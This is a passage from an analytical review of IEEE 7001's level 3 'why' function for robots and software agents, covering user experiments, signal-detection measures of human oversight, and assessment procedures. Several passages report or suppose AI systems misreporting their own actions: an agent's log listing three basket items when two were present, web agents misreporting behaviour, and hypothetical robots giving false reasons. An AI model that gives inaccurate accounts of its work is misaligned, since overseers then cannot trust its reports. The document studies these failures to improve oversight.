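The number of hits alone is a poor measure of judgement, because a nurse who flagged every episode would catch all 20 faults. Signal detection theory therefore separates how well a person can tell faulty episodes from correct ones (her sensitivity) from how readily she flags anything (her response bias). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how well people detect errors by AI systems. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas:

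*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

*H* is the share of faulty episodes that the nurse flags, and *F* is the share of correct episodes that she flags. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.282. A *d′* of 0 means she can't tell the two kinds of episode apart. A higher *c* means she needs stronger evidence before she flags an episode.

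Without explanations, *d′ = z(0.6) − z(0.3) = 0.253 + 0.524*, or about 0.78. With explanations, *d′ = z(0.5) − z(0.1) = 0 + 1.282*, or about 1.28. The nurses with explanations are better at telling faulty episodes from correct ones, but they miss ten faults instead of eight because they are more reluctant to flag anything. Perhaps the explanations showed that many stops were harmless but also made some real faults sound reasonable.

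A product designer may regard this result as a success because the nurses make two more correct judgements and raise four fewer false alarms, so they make fewer needless interruptions to the robot's work. A safety assessor may reject the function because the nurses also miss two more faults, either of which could be a drawer of medicines left unlocked. The two would disagree only about how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. In this test, the explanations do more good than harm only if a missed fault is less than twice as bad as a false alarm.

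Faults would be much rarer on a real ward. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 episodes were faulty and the nurses' rates stayed the same. Without explanations, they would miss four faults and raise 297 false alarms. With explanations, they would miss five and raise 99. The designer can now cite 198 fewer false alarms for one more missed fault, though the assessor may still refuse if that fault could kill a patient. The rates would probably change, however, because people who seldom encounter a fault tend to flag fewer episodes.

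*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a formula for how much evidence a person should require. Adapted to the robot, it is

*β\* = (P<sub>correct</sub> / P<sub>faulty</sub>) × (V<sub>accept</sub> + C<sub>false alarm</sub>) / (V<sub>hit</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)*

*P* is the probability of each kind of episode, *V* the value of a right judgement and *C* the cost of a wrong one. The nurse should flag an episode when the evidence is at least *β\** times as likely in a faulty episode as in a correct one. This threshold is higher when faults are rare and lower when missing one is worse. The first factor, the ratio of correct to faulty episodes, is 1 in the test but 99 on the ward, so the test alone can't show whether the nurses have become too reluctant to flag episodes.

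The designer and the assessor may not have to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed faults. The model predicts that nurses with a *d′* of 1.28 who flagged episodes readily enough to catch 12 faults would raise about three false alarms, compared with six without explanations. Training might achieve this, for example by teaching nurses to look for the bed that the robot mentions, but the manufacturer would have to repeat the test to find out.

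The test also needs many nurses to give a reliable result. With one nurse per group, the standard error of the difference in *d′* would be about 0.63, which is larger than the difference itself (0.50). If a nurse flags none or all of the episodes of one kind, *z* becomes infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count of flagged episodes and 1 to each total, which would change the values in the example to 0.74 and 1.18. The manufacturer and the assessor should agree before the test how many missed faults are acceptable, since afterwards each could choose the figure that suits them.

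## What experiments with users have found

### Contrastive, full and no explanations

Winikoff tested how people react to the contrastive explanations his algorithm produces. He randomly assigned each participant to get full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read six short scenarios, three about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. In one scenario, the robot has no mixer and mixes the batter by hand. The contrastive explanation is only that there is no mixer. The full explanation also includes the robot's goals of making pancake mix and making pancakes.

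After each scenario, participants rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should. Those who had read an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and their understanding. After the third scenario for each system, everyone answered a longer questionnaire about trust. At the end, all participants compared the full and contrastive explanations for each scenario.

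Winikoff excluded 57 of the 161 people who responded, 30 for failing at least one attention check and 27 for giving inconsistent answers about their trust in the systems. That left 104 people, about 35 per group. The 27 gave their inconsistent answers after the explanations, so excluding them could have made the groups less comparable.

The results differed from scenario to scenario. The table gives only statistically significant differences.

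| Scenario | Preferred explanation | Belief that the system acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The robot takes the ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Stronger with the contrastive explanation than with the full one |
| The robot mixes the batter by hand | Contrastive | Stronger with the contrastive explanation than with the full one |
| The robot flips a pancake with a spatula | Full | Stronger with no explanation than with the full one |
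| The drone, low on battery, flies towards a charging station | Full | Stronger with no explanation than with the full one |
| The drone hands over supplies | Neither | No difference |
| The drone flies to the depot for supplies | Neither | No difference |

In the spatula and charging scenarios, people preferred the full explanation, but those who had read it were less sure that the system had acted correctly than those given no explanation. A manufacturer that only asked customers which explanation they liked would have missed this.

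The choice of foil probably accounts for the preference in both cases. The contrastive explanation for the pancake left out that the first side was done. The contrastive explanation for the drone was that it had not yet reached the charging station, which explains why it didn't start charging at once but not why it needed to charge. Only the full explanation included the low battery.

Contrastive explanations had a clearer advantage in the longer questions about trust, which used a five-point scale.

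| Median trust | Pancake robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| No explanations | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full explanations | 3.0 | 3.17 |

The difference between contrastive and full explanations was significant for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and just significant for the drone (p = 0.042). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. Elsewhere, the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but both are still lower than the medians without explanations.

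The evidence on perceived understanding is weak. Contrastive explanations led to higher ratings of understanding only in the mixing scenario, with a p-value of 0.041. Six independent tests would produce at least one significant result by luck alone about 26% of the time. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail didn't differ significantly in any scenario.

The wording may also have put the full explanations at a disadvantage. The one for the ingredients gives five reasons, two of which overlap (the robot hasn't collected the ingredients, and it hasn't collected everything it needs). In the two supply scenarios, the full explanations describe the drone's task as guiding the first responder, when it was delivering supplies. The contrastive versions don't contain this apparent mistake. A well-edited full explanation might therefore do better.

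Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce trust. He also cites Kaptein and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to follow a system's recommendations when it explained them, perhaps because the explanations told people what they already knew. In Winikoff's own experiment, both systems had acted correctly, so participants' doubts about them were misplaced, but similar doubts could help a user whose robot had made a mistake.

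### Robots that explain themselves to a teammate

Explanations are particularly important when a robot refuses a request. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting computer game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help them right away. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over the rest of the mission if the robot had explained.

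Restoring trust is a benefit if the refusal was right, because a firefighter who stops trusting a good robot after one refusal loses its help. But the experiment measured only trust, not whether players could tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. If a software fault made a hospital robot refuse to deliver a medicine, a reasonable-sounding explanation could restore trust in the same way, and nobody would report the fault.

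An earlier experiment, *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, compared four conditions in which the robot stayed silent, reported what it was doing, reported both its actions and its reasons, or adapted its messages to the time pressure and their relevance. Online, 72 people worked with a virtual robot to find eight victims and carry them to safety in a set order within ten minutes. In general, people trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, and there was no sign that this increased their workload. These results support communication over silence, but level 3 requires more than communication. A delivery robot that displays "waiting for lift" on a screen communicates, but it has no "why" function.

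### Automated cars that explain manoeuvres

In a survey of 30 people for *What's Happening* (2025), 27 believed that their trust in an automated car would improve significantly if the car could explain its actions. Experiments with simulated cars suggest that the effect on trust depends on whether the explanations are correct.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of a simulated car in situations such as passing a cyclist or stopping for a pedestrian. Each video lasted 10 to 30 seconds, and the car explained its action in speech and on the dashboard. Participants watched nine scenarios in three versions each. The car drove identically and lawfully in all three, and only the explanation changed. If the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, it gave one of these explanations:

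- the correct one, that it was braking for a pedestrian
- the right action with a wrong reason, that it was braking for a cyclist
- a wrong action and a wrong reason, that it was merging right because of a cyclist

After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it or take control in that situation.

| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
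|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

An explanation that was wrong only about the reason reduced the share of people willing to rely on the car by a third. It also reduced their confidence in the driving, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving hadn't changed. The reaction is not unreasonable, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may have a fault in its recognition software that could affect its driving next time. Among explanations that gave the wrong action, those describing an action that would have caused an accident reduced confidence in the driving by 0.45 points more than the others.

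The experiment probably made the errors easier to notice than they would be on the road, because each person saw the same scene with three different explanations and could look straight at the pedestrian. Most participants were young (the average age was 23.6). Because every version included an explanation, the experiment can't show whether a correct explanation is better than none.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, examined how specific the explanations should be. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes each in a driving simulator. On one ride the explanations were vague, calling everything from bicycles to lorries a "vehicle" and traffic lights a "traffic sign", without giving the colour. On the other two they were specific enough to reveal any object the car had misidentified. One of 22 explanations was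 wrong on one of these rides, and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. None of the errors affected the driving.

| Average rating or count | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Presses of a button for feeling confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

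Passengers felt about equally safe with vague explanations and with specific ones that were nearly always right. The difference was 0.04 points, which is far from significant, although the paper's abstract associates vague explanations with lower feelings of safety. Specific explanations with many errors made passengers clearly more anxious. One passenger wrote that the car's mistakes "made me trust its judgement less".

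It would be bad for safety if manufacturers responded to this finding by keeping explanations vague so that passengers feel safe whatever the car gets wrong. A passenger who hears only about a "vehicle" can't notice that the car is unable to recognise cyclists. Omeiza and colleagues ask whether passengers need to know about harmless errors. The case for telling them is weak if they can do nothing about the errors, but stronger if they can take over the driving or decide not to use the car again.

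These experiments show only how explanations affect passengers' feelings about a car that drives well, because no participant had to predict what the car would do next or identify bad driving.

### Software agents that account for completed work

A user of a software agent often has a more definite task than a passenger, because she must decide whether to accept the agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people make that decision with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants.

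In the first study, employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks and could step in at any time. They had used other agents, but not this one. The table leaves out attempts that ended because of technical errors or lack of time.

| Task | Attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping basket | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna starters on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
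| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The participants found the record long and repetitive, and they missed small errors with large effects. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. An activity record can therefore mislead its reader if it contains the agent's description of an action instead of the result in the browser.

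The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's process, a summary focused on citations, and a summary setting out the specification that the answer had to meet. Participants had to judge whether the agent's answer was correct. They found the most errors with the specification, which they also liked best, and the fewest with the flowchart, which they liked least.

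Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They measured its effects with Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| What changed with the new interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Time needed to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy of the final judgement | 0.18 |
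| Confidence in the agent when the participant had missed an error | 0.85 |

People found errors faster, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. People also felt more confident when they were wrong, which is more worrying because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer is unlikely to check it again.

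Across the studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying that the agent had gone about the task in a "reasonable" way. Summaries of the overall process made this worse. To judge an agent that calculates the price of aquarium passes, a user needs to know which price it used for a two-year-old. A summary of how it visited the aquarium's website, found the prices and added them up may be true but still distract the user from the step that went wrong.

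By contrast, a user study of web agents for *ReUseIt* (2025) found that trust could collapse when an agent misreported its own behaviour. *ReUseIt* recommends checking an agent's claims against screenshots and the state of the web page, and alerting the user to any discrepancy. In the pizza order, such a check would have compared the three items in the log with the two in the basket.

### Explanations that make people too confident

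The IEEE working group saw the risk of over-confidence while drafting the standard. Winfield and colleagues expect explanations to build users' confidence in a system and to match that confidence to how well the system works. But they list over-confidence as an unresolved problem, citing research in which tools for explaining a model made people over-confident in it. They warn that this may add to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems more than they deserve.

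The experiments provide much more evidence that explanations build confidence than that they calibrate it, because nearly all the systems tested behaved correctly. People had to judge wrong results only in the studies of Magentic-UI, where the new interface made them more confident in the errors they missed.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports on a tool for Bayesian optimisation, a method by which software suggests which settings to try next. Explanations raised trust among 213 users, whether they came as pictures, rules or ordinary language. Users also rated the tool as more reliable and competent, but their ratings of how understandable and predictable it was did not rise as consistently. The tool was not a robot or an agent, but a "why" function in one could likewise make people consider it more reliable without clearly making them feel that they understand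 it better.

Whether a false explanation raises or lowers trust seems to depend on whether the listener can check it. Passengers who heard about a cyclist but saw a pedestrian lost confidence in the car. By contrast, Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended not to notice errors in explanations and believed the system anyway. If a care robot tells a woman that it drove round the dog, and there is no dog, she will notice and may doubt its driving as well. If it tells her that it brought different pills because her doctor changed the prescription, she can't check this from her chair. She is then more likely to believe a false explanation about the pills, where a mistake would be more dangerous.

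True statements can also persuade when they all support the same conclusion. A tester can measure this with conditions like those in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). In that experiment, one group sees a language model's answer with an explanation of why it is correct, and another also sees reasons why it might be wrong. Other groups see the model's reasoning, a summary of it, or the answer alone. If nurses accepted a faulty delivery after a one-sided explanation but questioned it after a two-sided one, the manufacturer would know that its explanations were persuading nurses rather than informing them.

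### Whether shorter or earlier explanations help

The evidence supports part of the argument that these problems come from badly designed explanations and that short, contrastive or well-timed ones would avoid them.

The best evidence for contrastive answers is that Winikoff measured higher trust with them than with full explanations. A 2021 experiment on automated driving, which Winikoff also cites, relates more closely to users' judgement. People who received contrastive explanations understood the car no better than those who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. Few of the other experiments asked people to judge something that had gone wrong.

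Shorter explanations are not always better, however. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), an older experiment on explanations of a robot's planned route, found that people trusted an explanation less when it was limited to the states that mattered for reaching the goal. They wanted more information about the actions along the way. This fits the result for Winikoff's drone, where people wanted the explanation to mention the low battery. A word limit doesn't distinguish between leaving out what the listener already knows and leaving out what she wanted to know.

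People can also prefer explanations that help them less. In an experiment by Koo and colleagues, summarised by Kaufman and colleagues, drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting, but they drove more safely when they heard both what it was doing and why.

The evidence on timing is less favourable to level 3. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) describes an experiment in which an automated car explained an action seven seconds before, one second before, seven seconds after or not at all. People understood the car better when the explanation came earlier. An answer to "why did you just do that?" comes after the action. For events that a system can foresee, such as a planned change of route, an announcement may therefore help more than the best answer afterwards, but a sudden stop leaves no time for one.

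The results for Magentic-UI suggest a different improvement, to content more than length. People found errors fastest when the interface listed the agent's assumptions. An agent could do the same in a short answer, as in this invented example: "Annual passes save you $90. I assumed that the two-year-old gets in free." The user can check that assumption in a few seconds, but nobody has yet shown that such answers make users' final judgements more accurate.

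### When users have to ask

In nearly all of these experiments, everyone in a group received the same explanations, whether or not they wanted them. At Level 3, however, the user has to decide to ask for one. The most direct test of explanations on request is a search-and-rescue experiment by Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*.

Sixty people, mostly young adults at or near Arizona State University, each worked with a robot searching a partly collapsed building in the computer game Minecraft. They watched the robot's video feed, marked victims and structural changes on a map, and exchanged text messages with it. A trained researcher secretly controlled the robot and replied with prepared phrases. On each of two 20-minute missions, the robot left its planned route when it met blocked passages or new openings.

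There were four conditions, with 15 people in each:

- The robot explained every departure from the plan without waiting for a question, and answered further questions.
- The robot explained only if the participant asked.
- The robot explained only if asked, and the participant had started the training session by asking it a question.
- The robot never explained, and replied to "why" questions that it was unable to help.

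Chiou and colleagues added the condition with special training because most people in a pilot test didn't ask for anything. The training made participants ask more questions, but mostly about the robot's location and progress, not its reasons.

The four groups did not differ significantly in the share of victims they identified correctly (p = 0.73), the accuracy of their maps (p = 0.14), their workload (p = 0.42) or their trust in the robot. In follow-up pairwise comparisons, people whose robot always explained had more accurate maps than people with the special training (p = 0.02), but did no better than people whose robot never explained. The difference from the training group is weak evidence, because there were six possible pairs and no significant difference overall.

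The paper nevertheless recommends that robots explain proactively and also answer questions. This advice is based partly on a statistical model in which a moderate number of explanations was associated with better results. The model can't show that the explanations caused those results, since more capable participants may have asked better questions. Wang and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that well-timed explanations improve team performance, a stronger claim than the comparison of the four groups supports.

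Explanations may have made so little difference for several reasons. Participants could usually see the blocked passage in the video, so they already knew why the robot had turned round. The robot also made no mistakes, so explanations had no faults to reveal. Participants were busy too, rating their workload at 24.5 out of 30 on average. According to Chiou and colleagues, asking for an explanation takes at least five steps, from working out what one needs to know to understanding the reply, whereas an unprompted message takes only two.

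The table compares the experiments on these points.

| Experiment | People | Who decided when an explanation came | Faulty behaviour to detect | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winikoff | 104 | The experimenter | None | More trust with contrastive than with full explanations; no clear gain over none |
| Webb and colleagues | 38 | The experimenter | None | Trust recovered better after an explained refusal |
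| Kaufman and colleagues | 232 | The experimenter | None in the driving | Wrong explanations reduced confidence in good driving |
| Omeiza and colleagues | 39 | The experimenter | None in the driving | Specific explanations with many errors increased anxiety |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 12 | The experimenter, who asked for a check | Wrong answers | Faster, not more accurate, and more confident when wrong |
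| Chiou and colleagues | 60 | The participant, in two of four groups | None | No significant difference between the groups |

None of these experiments tested whether people could predict the system's next action. Baer and colleagues found that people made poor predictions after inaccurate explanations, which suggests that a "why" function with false answers wouldn't help with prediction either. The table contains one small study of fault-spotting, which found no clear improvement. Most of the evidence concerns how people feel about a system that works properly.

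Experiments in which everyone gets an explanation could underestimate an on-demand function in one respect. People who ask have usually noticed something odd, so the answer is more likely to be new to them. Most people learn nothing from an unrequested explanation of why a robot took the ingredients from the cupboard. If confidence falls because the explanations are obvious, as Kaptein and colleagues suspect, an on-demand function should avoid much of that harm.

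In another respect, the experiments could overestimate the benefit, because people who don't ask for an explanation gain nothing. The participants in Chiou's pilot rarely asked, and neither did those who sat with the robot Pepper. If hearing an explanation raised a nurse's chance of judging an episode correctly by 20 percentage points, but she asked about only a quarter of episodes, her average gain would be five points. A tester would need about 16 times as many nurses to detect that gain as to detect the full 20 points, because the number of participants needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. A small experiment could therefore easily miss the benefit, even if the function helps everyone who uses it.

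The participants who checked Magentic-UI's work also knew that they were supposed to look for errors. Someone whose agent has just booked a holiday has no such instruction and may not open the record at all. Chiou's sessions lasted about an hour and a half and the simulated car rides less than an hour in total, so these experiments can't show whether people ask more often once they are used to a robot, or stop asking after a few weeks of sensible answers.

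## Assessing a finished system, and how far the requirement is used

IEEE 7001 has its own procedure for checking an existing system, the transparency assessment. For each group of people, an assessor goes through the levels and decides, yes or no, whether the system demonstrably has the property that each level requires. The result is a list of the levels reached for each group, with the evidence for each. A manufacturer can claim level 3 without showing that anybody asks for explanations or benefits from them.

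### The teddy bear's assessment

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on RoboTED, the fictional robot teddy bear from their work on ethical risks. The bear has cameras for eyes, recognises faces, crawls, and talks through an internet-based chatbot. They assume that its maker has since added the data recorder recommended in the risk assessment.

| Group | Levels reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
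| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public and bystanders | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it is switched on or wakes from sleep mode |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European safety standard for electric toys, and descriptions of the system and its validation |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A log of sensor readings, commands and motor outputs |
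| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

For users, the assessor starts with the manual. It shows parents how to help a child use the bear, explains the risks of addiction, deception and excessive trust, and covers protection against hackers and the deletion of personal data. The manual satisfies level 1, and the online guide satisfies level 2. Level 3 requires a function that explains what the bear has just done. The assessment lists none, so the bear does not reach level 3.

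A careful assessor should still answer no, even though the bear has a chatbot. The bear's log contains only inputs and outputs, not decisions or the reasons for them, so if a child asked the bear why it had crawled under the sofa, the chatbot would have no record of the reason to draw on. It would probably produce an answer anyway, and a lenient assessor might accept that as a "why" function.

A safety feature could also conflict with level 3. According to Robohub, the risk assessment led to ideas for new functions such as "RoboTed needs to sleep now", presumably to stop a child from playing for too long. If the child asked why the bear had stopped and it answered that it was sleepy, the explanation would be false, because a time limit had stopped it. The maker could keep the feature and have the bear answer truthfully, "I stop after an hour so that you can do something else."

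### What "compliant" tells a buyer

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches at least level 1 for one group. RoboTED complies, but it would also comply with only its manual, as would a care robot that introduced itself as a robot but could explain nothing. If an assessor records the highest level from 0 to 5 for each of the five groups, there are 6<sup>5</sup> = 7,776 possible results, and all of them count as compliant except level 0 for every group.

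Winfield and colleagues accept that the bare minimum might be adequate for some limited and harmless uses. A buyer who wants a "why" function can check that the assessment lists level 3 for users. A higher level does not guarantee this function, because the levels for users are not cumulative in the 2021 table.

### Whether the requirement is measurable

According to IEEE, the standard's purpose is to set out "measurable, testable levels of transparency". Winfield and colleagues report that the working group found this hard at first because transparency is not a physical property like energy consumption. The group settled on thresholds, each describing a quality that a system either has or lacks.

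For level 3, this works well for checking that the function exists, because two assessors who press the same button will nearly always agree on whether an answer appears. They may disagree about whether the answer was brief and immediate, but a manufacturer can settle that in advance by setting a word limit and a time limit.

Honesty is harder to assess. The honesty clause in the definition of transparency rules out invented reasons, but Winfield and colleagues do not say how many answers an assessor must check or how many must be true. In the hypothetical test of the hospital delivery robot, the cause that the robot named made a difference in 82% of stops. Under a strict reading of the clause, a single false answer would fail the robot, and hardly any robot with a camera could ever pass, whereas under a lenient reading, one true answer would show that the function exists. The wording of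 level 3 sets no threshold either, so two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same robot.

The published accounts also do not require a test with users, although the definition of transparency calls for information in a form meaningful to the recipient. An assessor who relies on her own impression of what is meaningful may get a result that nobody else can reproduce. *System Explanations* (Voorhees, 2021) describes a pilot study in which six judges, standing in for end users, rated explanations from programs that decide whether one text follows from another. More than half of the explanations received at least one rating of "poor" or worse and at least one of "good" or better, and 32 explanations received all five possible ratings. The study concerned text-processing software, but there is no obvious reason why judges would agree more about a robot's explanations.

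Other guidance does call for evidence from users. The White House's *Notice and Explanation*, archived guidance from the Biden administration, recommends assessing explanations through research on users' experiences, including user testing. The EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, which Winikoff and colleagues quote, includes a question about whether an organisation continuously surveys users about their understanding of the system's decisions. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) lists a similar measure, in which the organisation evaluates whether its information gives users an adequate understanding. These passages improve on IEEE 7001 by identifying the right thing to measure, but none of them specifies how much understanding is adequate.

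Level 3 therefore makes it possible to measure whether the function is present, but mostly not how good it is. This matters because, according to IEEE, the standard's guiding principle is that people should always be able to find out how and why a system acted. A buyer can close this gap by specifying in the contract the number of staged episodes, the share of answers that must name the real cause, and a test of users' judgement. The buyer should check the full text of IEEE 7001 before relying on it for any of these points.

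### A scoresheet for explanations

Winikoff and colleagues designed their scoresheet to supply some of the missing detail. It can describe a finished system or set requirements for a new one.

| Part of the scoresheet | What the assessor records |
|---|---|
| Basic information | Whether the source code and training data are available, and whether there is access to the developers and to trusted experts in the field |
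| Veracity | Whether the reliability of explanations is low or high, and what the developer did to ensure it |
| Global explanations | Whether there is information on how the system works and how well it works |
| Features of local explanations | Whether they are interactive, can be customised for individuals, and indicate confidence and how far they generalise |
| Concepts in explanations | Examples, features, beliefs, events, goals, actions, preferences, values or others |
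| Questions about the past | "Did it?", "why?", "why not?" and contrastive questions |
| Questions about the future | "Will it?", "why?", "why not?" and contrastive questions |
| Hypothetical questions | "What if?", what would have to change to get another outcome, and what could change without affecting the outcome |
| Automation | Whether the system generates explanations fully, partly or not at all by itself |

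IEEE 7001's example of a medical diagnosis program, which must answer clinicians' "why?" and "what if?" questions, shows what the scoresheet adds. Suppose the program suggests pneumonia and, when the doctor asks why, mentions a shadow on the X-ray. Under the standard, the assessor can record that it answered. With the scoresheet, she must also record how the program derived that answer, why anyone should believe it, whether the program reports its confidence to the doctor, and whether the reason would hold for other patients, such as children. She also records whether the doctor can ask why it suggested pneumonia instead of heart failure and which findings would have led to a different suggestion.

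The assessor can fill in the entry on veracity by asking the developers how the program generates explanations, or by looking for contradictions. Suppose two patients have the same shadow on their X-rays, but the program suggests pneumonia for only one of them. If it explains that suggestion by the shadow alone, the explanation must be incomplete or wrong, because the other patient has the shadow too. Winikoff and colleagues suggest searching for such pairs.

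Winikoff and colleagues tried the scoresheet on six systems. A service robot that can serve coffee keeps a log of what it did and why, so its explanations are reliable, but its developers have to put them together by hand, so it would not meet the level 3 requirement for an immediate answer. ChatGPT answered instantly, but the reliability of its answers was unknown. A taxi-scheduling system was hard to score because it combines a planning program, whose choices developers can explain reliably, with a learned component that offers no explanations. Winikoff and colleagues recommend a single scoresheet with notes on which answers apply to which component, since an overall rating of "high" would mislead a buyer.

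The scoresheet is an improvement because an assessor can't complete it without considering whether the explanations are true. But it doesn't define "high" reliability numerically, and it has no entries for the length or speed of an answer or for the results of a test with users. Only its three designers had used it when they published it, so nobody had established whether independent assessors would complete it the same way. For level 3, it works best as a supplement to the standard's requirement for a brief, immediate answer.

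### What designers thought of level 3

Between September and December 2021, Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 designers, a term the standard defines broadly to include developers, engineers and product managers. They also interviewed 22 of them. Most of the designers worked in Europe, on products such as glucose prediction, content moderation and recruitment software. Thirty of the 36 who answered the question agreed that designing for transparency was important, but only ten of the 40 said they were likely to provide level 3. All questions were optional, so the share among those who answered this one may have been somewhat higher than a quarter.

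The survey also asked how difficult each level would be to provide.

| Level for users | Difficult | Neither | Easy | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, general information | 6 | 7 | 17 | 2 |
| 2, interactive training material | 16 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3, explanation of the latest activity | 11 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| 4, explanation for a given situation | 12 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 5, continuous explanation | 26 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

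Opinion on level 3 was evenly divided, and designers rated it easier than level 2. The working group had thought level 3 was harder, at least for robots. Most of the designers built software, where showing a short message on a screen may seem easy. Some may also have thought about how to display a reason but not how to make sure it was the real one.

Across the levels, the obstacles were often organisational. Twenty-four of the 40 mentioned a lack of time and 18 mentioned conflicting priorities, while 13 lacked tools and methods. Language models, which became widely available after the study, have probably made level 3 easier to build, but they don't give product managers a reason to prioritise it over features that customers pay for.

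In the interviews, each designer discussed one level in one of the standard's scenarios, the video website or the loan company. Four considered the level appropriate, 11 only under certain conditions, and seven not at all. Judging by how Schor and colleagues distributed the levels, only seven people discussed level 3, so their objections are more informative than their approval rate.

One objection was that an explanation comes too late. A product manager called level 3 "pointless" for the loan company because applicants should know how it uses their data before they hand it over. The designer who wanted video makers to know the website's criteria in advance made a similar point. Neither argument makes level 3 unnecessary, because an applicant who has read all the criteria still doesn't know which one led the company to refuse her.

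Another objection was that an explanation is useless if the listener can't act on it. A product manager in finance said that a refused applicant needs to know the next steps, since otherwise the explanation is "just a justification from the provider". He was discussing level 1, but the point applies equally to level 3. A builder can address it by including what the user can do, as the delivery robot does when it says what will end the stop. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a survey on generative AI, includes a link for reporting an error or requesting a review among the possible additions to a chatbot's answer. Level 3 doesn't require an explanation to include next steps or such a link.

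More than half of the interviewees felt that the levels didn't give them enough information to build anything. One engineer wanted to know what a level 3 system would look like and what the user would do and when. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge the lack of detailed advice but see the assessment and specification procedures as a strength. Schor and colleagues accept that standards needn't provide detailed design guidance, but think designers should at least be able to tell what the levels mean in practice.

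The reply is convincing for questions about screens and buttons, whose answers differ between a teddy bear and a loan company. More specialised guidance can cover these questions. Microsoft's *Local explanations*, for example, advises designers on what to do if the interface doesn't receive the information needed for an explanation. But the reply doesn't settle how much activity an explanation must cover or how accurate it must be, and those questions decide whether a product passes. A standard meant to have testable levels should specify both or leave them to a more specific standard, and the more specific standards planned as offshoots of IEEE 7001 have not appeared.

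### Evidence of use by late 2026

There is little public evidence that anyone uses the requirement. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published IEEE 7001 assessments of commercial products and no procurement rules that demand level 3. The two worked examples by Winfield and colleagues concern fictional products. Companies may still carry out assessments privately, since a specification is normally an internal document. But manufacturers and buyers have no published assessment of a real product to use as a model or for comparison.

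Most of the visible mentions of the standard are listings and citations. It appears in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, in the review *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) and in the reference list of *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and similar systems. These show that researchers and policy specialists know about the standard, but not that any company has built a function because of it.

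*Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott and colleagues including Winfield, comes closest to a real case. It combines a planning tool called the ethics canvas with the method of BS 8611. An ethical risk assessment of this kind could serve as evidence for level 2 for lawyers and expert witnesses, as it does for the teddy bear, but it doesn't establish whether the robot can tell a nurse why it has stopped.

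Existing certification schemes don't fill the gap. IEEE (2022) has published transparency criteria for CertifAIEd, its certification programme for the ethics of autonomous systems. They cover the factors that encourage or inhibit transparency in products and organisations. Such a certificate isn't proof of level 3 unless it explicitly covers the "why" function. A later IEEE transparency standard, IEEE 3152, published in May 2025, is about telling humans and machines apart (IEEE, 2025). That is closer to the teddy bear's announcement that it is a robot than to a "why" function. Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 12792, the taxonomy of disclosures, as a European standard, according to a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2025).

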